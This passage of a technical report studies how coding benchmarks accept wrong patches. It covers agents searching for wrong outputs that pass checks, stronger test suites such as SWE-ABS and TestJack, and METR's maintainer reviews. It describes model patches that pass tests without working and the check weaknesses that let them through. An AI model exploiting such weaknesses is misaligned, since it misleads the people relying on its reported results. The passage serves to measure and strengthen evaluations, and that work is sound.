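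Rajan therefore compared the affected tasks with random selections that had the same difficulty and the same number of tasks that the searcher could pass. For the first run, 9% of the random selections had a gap at least as large. Pooling the three runs gave clearer evidence, since the 29 tasks affected in at least two runs had a gap of 30.9 points and only 1.4% of random selections had a gap at least that large. Weak tests may therefore raise the scores somewhat, but there are few unaffected tasks for comparison, because 35 of the 39 tasks that the searcher could pass in at least one run were also affected in at least one run.

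A faulty audit can have a larger gap than a corrected one. Sonnet 4's unchecked list of 14 tasks had a gap of 14.1 points, positive for 123 of the 134 entries. Removing the three tasks listed by mistake cut the gap to 7.6 points, so anyone who used the gap to choose between the two lists would have chosen the wrong one. Random selections of tasks of similar difficulty matched the 14.1 points 8% of the time. For a single agent trained on R2E-Gym, the difference on the same list, 43% against 29%, was well within what chance would produce.

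### Wrong patches that nobody asked for

To see how often wrong patches pass when a model is trying to solve the task, Rajan examined training data from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks made by planting bugs in working software. Its makers had released 5,016 records of agents' attempts that passed their tests, and had trained another model on them.

Rajan compared patches from 12 software projects with the reference fixes, taking one patch per task and leaving out those identical to the reference. Of 873 patches, 530 behaved differently on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The share of wrong patches among the 873 is therefore 6.9%, with a 95% interval from 5.4% to 8.7%. Including the identical patches would lower this share by about half a percentage point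 if they are as common in these projects as in the rest of the data.

That interval covers only sampling variation. A second model, which did not see the first model's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 cases were wrong and judged another 32 wrong. The share judged wrong is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of the cases, so this range reflects disagreements between the models but not mistakes they share.

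Two other training sets gave lower figures. In R2E-Gym's data, the first reviewer judged 26 of 485 patches wrong (5.4%). In Open-SWE-Traces, released by NVIDIA, the reviews confirmed that 9 of 384 were wrong (2.3%). That figure would rise to 4.4% if the eight others that only one of two models marked wrong were also wrong.

The 57.8% from the search is a share of tasks and the 6.9% from SWE-smith is a share of passing patches, so they don't conflict. They also come from different tasks, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

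### Both measurements on one benchmark

Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a benchmark of 113 original programming tasks with hand-written checks of what the code does. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 search for wrong outputs that would pass the checks on 112 of these tasks and on tasks from three other recent benchmarks. For most tasks, it made one attempt without seeing the tests and one after reading them. A wrong output counted only if it failed a new test or a corrected version of the check, and the reference solution passed that same test or check.

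| Benchmark | Tasks searched | Affected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

The first row is striking because the maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours repairing the benchmark. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), they had discarded 33 tasks whose tests didn't check the whole required change, but they wrote no new tests apart from one added assertion. On another 35 of the 100 tasks, Rajan found a passing patch but couldn't tell whether it was correct, so the true share could be much higher than 23%.

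For DeepSWE, Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available. Of these, 542 behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models independently labeled 47 of those 542 wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 as wrong, judged 20 harmless, and left 15 undecided. The 12 confirmed patches are 0.9% of the 1,344 checked.

For 8.0% of the tasks, the search found a wrong patch that could pass, while only 0.9% of the patches that had passed were confirmed wrong. Both figures are lower bounds. The second probably leaves out the tasks with the weakest known tests, because Rajan examined only the 103 tasks "not already fixed or excluded", and 103 is 112 minus the nine for which the search found a wrong patch. If those nine were left out, the 12 patches confirmed wrong came from eight other tasks, so at least 17 of the 112 would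 have tests that accept a wrong patch, nearly twice the number the search found.

Another audit that Rajan cites, TestJack, wrote new tests for individual passing attempts and refuted 43.5% of those it examined on DeepSWE. It used attempts from different models and a looser rule for confirming errors. Even so, 43.5% and 0.9% are far too far apart to treat either as a settled error rate.

Rajan repeated the check on the older Terminal-Bench 2 and found that 4 of 142 passing results (2.8%) were wrong. This rate doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because most of the 22 tasks were chosen because their tests covered few of the requirements.

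### When a search finds nothing

Terminal-Bench-Science checks scientific results such as fitted values and reconstructed maps. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour on each of the benchmark's tasks to find a wrong result that would pass, without reading the tests or tampering with them. The agent found no such result on any of the 61 tasks that finished.

Simple alterations worked better than the agent. Rajan took the reference results for 40 tasks and corrupted them in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 checks accepted results that were clearly wrong. One examined only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table with the main answers missing. The agent had completed its attempts at four of those five tasks without getting a wrong output accepted.

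The agent looked for ways to pass without doing the work, while the alterations exposed tolerances that were too wide and values that the check never read. So when a search finds no wrong outputs that pass, that is evidence only about the kinds of error it tried, and a model trained against the same check might try others.

### The benchmark maker's own figures

Datacurve, the company that made DeepSWE, published an audit of its own check and SWE-Bench Pro's. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

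| Benchmark | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve's own site gives slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro, 8% and 25%.

The 8.5% and 24% are probably shares of all attempts, not a false-acceptance rate and a false-rejection rate. VentureBeat also reports that SWE-Bench Pro's check gave the wrong verdict on about a third of all attempts, which matches the sum of the two figures, 32.5%. If 8.5% were a share of the wrong patches and 24% a share of the correct ones, the overall error rate would have to lie between those two numbers. If both are shares of all attempts, the false-acceptance rate is higher than 8.5%. It would be 17% if half of the patches were wrong.

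On the same reading, DeepSWE's 0.3% is about 3 of 900 attempts. If a third of the attempts passed, 0.3% of all attempts would be 0.9% of the passing ones, which matches Rajan's figure. The match is only suggestive, because Rajan examined different patches and a later version of the benchmark. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) kept the tasks but changed how the benchmark runs the checks and removed unreliable tests. The SWE-Bench Pro figures also come from before that benchmark was repaired.

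Datacurve had a commercial interest in the outcome. It produces coding datasets with leading AI developers, according to its *Foundational Execution Capabilities* (2026), and it released the audit while launching DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, also competes with Datacurve in the data business (Brandom, 2025, *Datacurve raises $15 million to take on Scale AI*). However, Datacurve published its tasks and the agents' attempts, so outsiders can repeat the judging. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. This supports the general criticism of the benchmark but not the 8.5% figure, because a broken task doesn't necessarily accept wrong patches.

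### Turning finds into new tests

Each output confirmed to be wrong despite passing the checks can be turned into a new test, provided that the test rejects that output and accepts the reference. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests for the SWE-bench tasks and ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Adding those tests to the benchmark would have made it reject correct work.

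A language model was a poor substitute for running the tests. Over four versions of the experiment, it approved 92 tests as able to catch the wrong patch they were written for. Running the tests could check 61 of those verdicts, and 30 were wrong. Of those 30 tests, 14 rejected the reference fix and 16 accepted both the reference fix and the wrong patch. In the first version, the model's verdicts counted 7 of 8 affected tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

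Running everything also exposed two faults in Rajan's own software. Three of the four versions had written tests against patches from the wrong file, where 19 of the 20 patches differed from the ones Rajan had confirmed. A separate script had applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and silently dropped the rest, so it tested partial patches that no searcher had written.

Rajan decided every case by running the tests, and obtained working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches eventually found in the SWE-smith data. For the other 34, no test both accepted the reference and rejected the wrong patch. All 12 wrong patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard now fail a new test. Rajan then ran those new tests on every passing patch for the same eight tasks, from all the models on the leaderboard. They rejected 31 of 437 patches, including the 12 already confirmed as wrong and 19 that no reviewer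 had examined.

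## Re-judging accepted outputs with a stronger checker

An output that fails a stricter test, like the 19 unexamined DeepSWE patches, is suspect, but someone still has to confirm that it is wrong. A five-step audit with a stronger checker does this for a whole collection of accepted outputs.

1. Collect outputs that the first check accepted, either all of them or a random sample, and record which solvers produced them.
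2. Build a more thorough check. It can run existing tests that the first check left out, add new inputs, or compare each output's behaviour with the reference solution.
3. Confirm that the new check accepts the reference solution, then run it on the collected outputs. Repeat every failure to rule out tests that fail at random.
4. Adjudicate each disagreement by deciding from the stated requirement whether the output is wrong, correct or impossible to judge.
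5. Divide the number of confirmed wrong outputs by the number re-judged, and report the undecided ones separately.

The result estimates w, the wrong share of accepted outputs, and not the false-acceptance rate, a.

### Why disagreement is not the error rate

Suppose the stronger checker rejects a share s of the wrong outputs in the collection and a share f of the correct ones. The share of all the outputs that it rejects is then

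d = s × w + f × (1 − w)

If 100 of 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong, a checker that rejects 60% of wrong outputs (s) and 5% of correct ones (f) will reject 60 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones. The share it rejects, d, is therefore 10.5%. That is close to the true error rate of 10%, but only because the 45 correct outputs it rejects nearly cancel the 40 wrong ones it misses. Changing only s to 100% would raise d to 14.5%, and changing only f to 0 would lower it to 6%.

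Reviewing the 105 rejections removes the 45 mistaken ones and leaves 60 confirmed errors, or 6% of the 1,000 accepted outputs. This is a lower bound on the error rate, because 40 of the 895 outputs that both checks accepted are also wrong, and nobody has reviewed any of the 895. Reviewing a random sample of those outputs would give a rough estimate of how many errors remain.

A stronger checker rejects correct outputs when its tests require something that the request leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message. It misses errors that its inputs don't trigger and errors that its author shares with the solver. Wu and colleagues warn that a newly generated test can rest on the same misreading of the issue as the faulty patch, which is a particular risk when one language model writes both.

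### Larger test suites

EvalPlus, described in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), was an early stronger checker for code written by language models. It tests programs on inputs written by a language model and on automatically altered versions of existing inputs. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), EvalPlus gave HumanEval 81 times as many tests and lowered models' pass rates by 13.6% to 15.3% on average. Such a fall measures raw disagreement between the two test suites, which can include correct programs that the larger suite rejected. In Zhang's MBPP study, only about half of the programs that a larger suite rejected were actually wrong.

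*UTBoost* (2025) applied the same idea to SWE-bench. Its model-written tests exposed 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a more aggressive two-stage system. In the coverage stage, a language model writes new tests based on the issue, the reference fix and the tests that came with it. It then finds and loosens tests that depend on details of the reference fix. Next, the system finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model writes more tests to reach any of these lines that no test has run.

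The mutation stage then looks for wrong fixes that still pass. The model writes altered versions of the reference fix that pass the benchmark's original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference. If an equivalent version fails a new test, the model loosens the test. If a version that isn't equivalent passes, the model writes a test to reject it.

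Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran both their own tests and UTBoost's on the patches. The rank correlation in the table compares the order of the agents before and after the added tests, and a value of 1 means the order didn't change.

| Added tests | Tasks with a rejected patch | Patches rejected | Average fall in score | Rank correlation |
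|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 points | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.22 points | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS | 251 | 2,184 (19.78%) | 14.56 points | 0.82 |

The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent that had achieved it dropped to fifth place. The second-place agent moved to first with 65.4%. The five leading agents were originally within 2.4 points of each other, so small score changes can reorder them. Even UTBoost's tests, which lowered the average score by less than a point, changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents.

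The model's initial tests, before any refinement, lowered the average score by 10.34 points, which was most of the total fall. Extra coverage increased the fall to 11.30 points, and the mutation stage increased it to 14.56.

The middle row of the table concerns tests that were too specific. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks (10.6%) where the tests required behaviour peculiar to the reference fix. They revised or removed those requirements, and the count of 2,184 rejections reflects this correction. They call the 10.6% a false-negative rate, but it is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which is f in the formula above.

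Without the 53 tasks, there are 1,683 rejections. The 15.2% is slightly too low for the remaining tasks because its denominator still includes patches for the excluded ones. If the excluded tasks had an average number of passing patches, the share would be about 17%.

The other 501 rejections come from 45 of the corrected tasks, about 11 per task, compared with about 8 per task for the other 206. Either the original tests for these 45 tasks were unusually weak or some of the corrected tests are still too specific, and it isn't possible to tell which from the counts.

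Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to mismatched types, boundary cases and a few other causes. Every category was a kind of error in the patch, so the analysis doesn't measure how many rejections were mistaken.

### When independent solutions can settle the answer

Adjudication is easier for programming contests, because the problem statement determines the right output for every permitted input. This helped Xie and colleagues check the 746 AtCoder programs flagged by their GPT-5.4 agent's inputs. They verified errors in 589 of them, or 2.9% of the 20,375 accepted programs. Their method for ruling out the other 157 is a good model for adjudication.

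The expected output for each input was the majority answer from eight accepted human solutions to the same problem, no two of which were near copies. The agent had seen one of the eight while writing its inputs, but one solution can't form a majority by itself. Three reference solutions would have been enough to confirm all 589 errors, while one would have confirmed only 92.5% of them.

The eight reference solutions were themselves accepted programs and could all be wrong in the same way. The team therefore compared each flagged program with up to 80 other accepted programs for the same problem, and withdrew the flag if most of them agreed with it. This removed 125 flags, 123 of them on one problem, for which the team went on to compare all 200 accepted programs in its sample. Keeping the flags on that problem would have raised the error count by about a fifth. The team also checked some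 disputed cases against brute-force solutions, which are slow programs that try every possibility.

As a further test, a language model wrote new solutions to the problems, and the team ran them on 188 inputs on which programs had given wrong answers. The model had no access to the expected outputs or the flagged programs' answers. None of the new results contradicted the eight reference solutions. On one problem, though, the new solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the wrong programs, and only a brute-force check exposed the mistake.

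Each problem also needed a validator, a small program that rejects inputs the problem statement forbids. A language model wrote it from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs the validator would judge. The validator had to accept every official input and reject an empty one. The team then tested a selection of the validators on 354 badly formatted inputs and 62 well-formatted but forbidden ones, such as a tree containing a loop. The validators rejected all of them. A validator that is too strict can only lower the error count, because it discards valid inputs that could reveal errors.

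The validators mattered more than any other safeguard. Without them, the count across all five agents would have been about 2,000 programs instead of 906.

The human check that overturned none of the finds also limits how many of the 906 could still be mistakes. Of the programs in that check, 202 were drawn at random within each problem, with a cap on the number from any one problem. When a sample of n contains no mistakes, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is

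z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For n = 202, this is 3.84 / 205.84, or 1.87%, which would be about 17 of the 906 programs. The calculation treats the 202 judgements as independent, but mistakes in expected outputs tend to affect a whole problem, as happened with the 123 withdrawn flags. Sampling across the problems makes such a cluster easier to notice.

The 1.87% limit covers only false findings. The overlap between agents gives a rough estimate of how many errors all five missed. The GPT-5.4 agent found 589 wrong programs, the other four agents together found 776, and 459 appeared in both sets. The calculation used earlier for tagged fish then gives 589 × 776 / 459, or about 996 wrong programs. That would be 4.9% of the accepted programs, compared with the 4.4% found. The real number is probably higher, because an error that is easy for one agent to find is usually easy for the others too.

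Even a complete count would describe only this sample, which consists of the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, about 9% of those available. The audit also ignored programs whose only fault was running too slowly.

### When the request leaves behaviour open

A bug report in a large software project rarely specifies the right behaviour for every input, and there is usually only one trusted fix. Auditors often start with differential testing, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for differences.

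*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) introduces PatchDiff, a tool to re-judge accepted patches. PatchDiff finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. It then shows the patch and the reference fix to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and prompts it for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each version and discards tests whose results vary between runs of the same version.

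This tool produced part of the audit of 877 SWE-bench patches described in the first section. It found differences in 260 of them (29.6%). Reviewers examined 77 of the 260, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and left 51 undecided.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch turned off the check in the reported situation, so SymPy accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. Another patch, for saving and reloading a chart, was left undecided. The reference fix kept the chart's drawing surface available after reloading, while the patch left it empty, and nothing in the issue showed which was right.

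Wang and colleagues extended these judgements to all 877 accepted patches. In the reviewed sample, 22 of 77 patches were wrong. If the same share of the 260 is wrong, that is about 74 patches. PatchDiff had found no difference in another 23 patches, but they failed the project's own tests, only some of which SWE-bench runs. This gives an estimated total of 97 wrong patches, or about 11% of those accepted. Counting the undecided patches as wrong would raise the share to about 31%. The range is this wide because some requests are unclear, so reviewing more patches would do little to narrow it.

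### Tests written for each patch

TestJack (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a system that starts from the request instead of the reference fix. For each accepted patch, an agent sets up three copies of the software, one with the patch, one with the reference fix and one with neither. The agent breaks the request into requirements and notes which the official tests don't cover. It then writes tests for requirements that the patch may violate. Each test must pass with the reference fix and fail with the patch. A second agent compares each test with the request alone and rejects any test that requires something the request doesn't.

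For example, one request for Navidrome, a music server, was to store the image files for each album, and it explicitly required a new database column. One patch added the field to the program but didn't create the column. It passed because the only official test checked that the program could find an image in a folder.

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%), which would lower the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. They used only a few tasks from SkillsBench, which tests agents on varied practical work, and SWE-Marathon, which tests them on long software projects. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows the number of refuted attempts divided by the total number that were either refuted or rejected by the official tests. This calculation assumes that every rejected attempt was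 wrong.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Refuted share of passes (w) | Implied false-acceptance rate (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 22.7% |

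The refuted share varies sevenfold, but the implied false-acceptance rate stays between 23% and 27%. Most of the variation in w therefore seems to come from how often the models succeeded, not from how good the tests were. Yao and colleagues point out that DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest refutation rates even though their makers wrote the tests to avoid weak ones. On this calculation, those tests are about as strong as the ones SWE-bench inherited from software projects. The true values of a are higher wherever the official tests rejected correct work, and the same models did not attempt every benchmark.

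Yao and colleagues also have a rule for requirements that a request only implies. If at most half of the models ignore such a requirement, a patch that violates it counts as wrong. If more than half ignore it, the request is considered unclear, and violating the requirement doesn't make a patch wrong. In one DeepSWE task, the request introduced a flag showing whether a scrolling log is following its newest entry, but didn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The new test passed with the reference fix and failed with all 30 patches, because the patches followed a different reasonable reading of the request than the reference did. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have an unclear request. The rule can also lead to real errors being accepted, since several models may misread a clear request in the same way.

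A cheaper version of TestJack shows how unstable such verdicts can be. It audits up to three patches per task in depth and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE it refuted 1,822 attempts, compared with 1,240 in the full audit, and both versions refuted only about 902 of the same attempts. They agreed on 56% of the passing attempts, while two unrelated audits with the same refutation rates would have agreed on about 48%. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear requests, because a test based on one debatable reading can reject every patch for a task.

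### Counting only what a patch broke

An audit can avoid many disputes over what the request meant by checking whether the fix damaged features it should have left alone. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. They collected 1,854 different patches that were written by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and had passed the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged each patch without seeing the tests or the reference fix.

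A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a short script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output with the original code and with the reference fix, but a different output with the patch. By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were wrong. In a blind check of 15 such patches, one of the researchers judged 10 wrong and another judged 12 wrong.

The rule misses incomplete fixes, because in those cases the original code and the reference fix behave differently. It also depends on finding a script that runs. Both models judged the same 656 patches (35%) wrong, including 172 without a confirming script, and 1,137 (61%) were judged wrong by at least one model. The 26.1% figure counts each distinct patch once, however often the model produced it. If the model produced some patches more often than others, the share of all its passing attempts that are wrong could be higher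 or lower.

Zhang and colleagues then turned the scripts into permanent tests. They kept a test only if it accepted the reference fix and every passing patch that they hadn't confirmed as wrong. The surviving tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample from training. TestJack's shared tests caught 72% of the errors that its full audit found, but about half of the patches they rejected were ones that the full audit had not rejected.

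### What each audit counts as wrong

The five audits all began with accepted outputs, but they used different rules to decide which of them were wrong.

| Audit | An accepted output is wrong if | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | it fails on a permitted input where independent solutions agree on the answer | 2.9% with one agent, 4.4% with five |
| Wang and colleagues | it fails the project's other tests, or reviewers find that it violates the requirement | about 11% |
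| Yu and colleagues | it fails an added test that the reference fix passes | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | two models judge it wrong and it changes behaviour that the reference fix preserved | 26.1% |
| Yao and colleagues | it fails a test of the request that the reference fix passes and a second agent approves | 34.4% |

One set of patches shows how much the rule matters. The task was to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that skip the conversion and would fail if the password were stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong and use them as their main example of a weak test suite.

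Their summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so reviewers following Wang and colleagues might have marked the patches undecided. The study's 30 agents can have produced at most 30 passing patches for this task, so at least five in six of the passing patches skipped the conversion. The request would then probably be at fault under the rule that Yao and colleagues use for implied requirements. Zhang and colleagues would count the patches as wrong only if the old code had already handled passwords stored as numbers.

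Yao and colleagues tested this kind of disagreement by running SWE-ABS on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. The SWE-ABS tests rejected 248 passing attempts, of which they had refuted only about half in their own audit.

On SWE-bench Verified alone, the share of accepted patches found to be wrong is 1.0% with UTBoost's tests, 7.6% with TestJack, about 11% with PatchDiff and human review, and 19.8% with SWE-ABS. UTBoost and SWE-ABS judged the same patches, so the whole gap between 1.0% and 19.8% comes from the tests. TestJack instead judged patches from GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 80.5% of its attempts, and PatchDiff judged patches from three systems that passed between 53% and 62%. The difference between 7.6% and 11% could therefore come from the solvers, the audits or both.

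## Comparing the check with expert judgement

The audits described so far relied mainly on programs to expose errors, with people or models judging the disputed cases. That approach fails when some requirements are unwritten, such as a software project's conventions. It also fails when no program can settle the question, such as whether a journal article supports the sentence that cites it. In these cases, an expert has to read the outputs that the check accepted.

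Expert readers make mistakes too, so the formula for a stronger checker, d = s × w + f × (1 − w), also applies to their verdicts. Suppose they reject 30% of the accepted outputs (d), including 80% of the wrong ones (s) and 15% of the correct ones (f). The share of accepted outputs that are wrong (w) is then (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or about 23%.

### Designing the comparison

The reviewers should know the requirements that the check leaves out. For open-source software, suitable reviewers are usually the maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, or merges. Reviewers also need a precise question, because they can answer "Would you merge this?" and "Does this do what the issue asks?" differently, and only the second tests whether the code works. If they give a reason for each rejection, researchers can calculate how often the check accepts wrong outputs by either standard.

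Past merge decisions are a poor substitute for a fresh review, because developers may have accepted a change simply because it passed the automatic checks. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 proposed changes to build code (the files that control how software is compiled and packaged), all written by AI agents. Developers merged 238 of them (61.4%), in most cases immediately after the checks passed and without editing anything.

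Reviewers should not know who or what produced an output. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked software reviewers how willing they would be to accept a revision without further explanation once it had passed its automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI revision than a human one, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The respondents were not judging real code, but their answers suggest that reviewers would reject more patches simply because they knew an AI had written them.

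Known-good outputs mixed into the queue show how often reviewers reject correct work (f), and planted errors show how often they catch wrong outputs (s). Having two people independently judge the same outputs shows how much the verdict depends on the reviewer. When they disagree, a third person can decide, or someone can run the code. The original verdicts are worth keeping because the settled answers alone don't show how uncertain the judgements were.

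### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

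METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged for the same tasks. It did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches a second time. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the test scores and the lower acceptance rates from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap.

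The two gaps together imply the averages in the table.

| Standard | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests | about 58% |
| Maintainer accepts the patch | about 23% |
| Maintainer accepts the patch, divided by 0.68 | about 34% |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR describes roughly half of the passing patches as unmergeable even after adjustment, but by these averages the share is closer to 42%.

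Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests, based on adding up the counts for the five models. The remaining 31 match a small group of failing patches that the maintainers also reviewed. The maintainers approved a failing patch on only one of the 27 tasks in that group. METR did not choose the group at random, but it used the result to support the main analysis's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests.

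The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the larger gap for pytest could reflect weaker tests or a stricter reviewer. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so their verdicts don't show how often two maintainers would agree on the same patch.

METR checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue, and found no sign of either. It also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores from model to model. This evidence is weak, because the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the models that were the best available at their release are included.

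### What dividing by 68% assumes

Suppose that a share q of the passing patches deserve to be merged. Maintainers accept a share u of those and, by mistake, a share v of the rest. The share they accept overall is then

m = q × u + (1 − q) × v

and solving for q gives

q = (m − v) / (u − v)

METR's adjustment, m / u, equals q only if maintainers never accept a bad patch (v = 0). With m at 39.5% and u at 68%, the estimate of q changes considerably as v rises.

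| Bad patches accepted by mistake (v) | Passing patches that deserve merging (q) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 41% |

Measuring v would have required planting bad patches that pass the tests. The maintainers approved few of the 31 failing patches, so v may be low, but bad patches that fail the tests are probably easier to recognise than bad patches that pass.

The adjustment also assumes that all the human patches deserved merging and that maintainers reject good AI patches equally often. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If they would accept only 60% of good patches they had never seen, q would be 66% instead of 58%. But the human patches were a random half of those for all 95 tasks, while the models' passing patches came only from tasks that a model could pass. If those tasks were easier and maintainers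 accepted more than 68% of the human patches on them, the adjustment makes q too high.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. An acceptance rate of 68% corresponds to 32 patches, and the 95% Wilson interval is 54% to 80%. Dividing by those limits gives gaps of about 15 and 29 points, respectively. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty.

Finally, not every rejection of a human patch was a mistake. The issues are old, and project standards may have become stricter since, in which case the maintainers were applying the current rule consistently. The unadjusted figure then reflects whether a maintainer would merge a patch today, and the adjusted one compares the models with people whose patches face the same rule. Many of the rejected human patches needed little work. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to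 being mergeable. Applying that looser standard to the models' patches too, instead of the merge decision, shrinks the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

### Which rejections are false acceptances

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most rejections: the patch failed to fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. If "wrong" means the software doesn't work as requested, the tests wrongly accepted a patch only when maintainers rejected it for one of the first two reasons. Both the 24-point and the 35-point gap therefore overstate how often the tests accepted code that doesn't work.

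The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing patches functionally faulty. Claude 4 Opus turned many failures into patches with only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. Two models with the same rejection rate could therefore have very different numbers of false acceptances.

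To estimate w from a review like this, researchers would divide the number of passing patches rejected for faulty function or broken code by the number of passing patches reviewed. The 68% baseline can't correct that figure, because it also reflects human patches rejected for style. The right control is the share of human patches that maintainers rejected for a functional reason. The maintainers had no automatic tests to run during the review, so they judged function by reading the code. A script that demonstrates each alleged fault would make the count more reliable.

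METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, recorded every fault in each patch instead of one main reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. Researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. The table gives the share of those attempts with each fault.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
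|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or incorrect | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

None of the four passing patches was ready to merge, and the researchers estimated that they would need an average of 26 minutes of further work. The share of accepted patches that were wrong is therefore 100% if a patch must be ready to merge, and 25% if its code only has to work. The 25% figure is very uncertain because it comes from one faulty patch out of four, and its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 70%. The reviewers were also METR staff who knew that an AI had written the patches, with no human patches mixed in. The 2026 study corrected both weaknesses.

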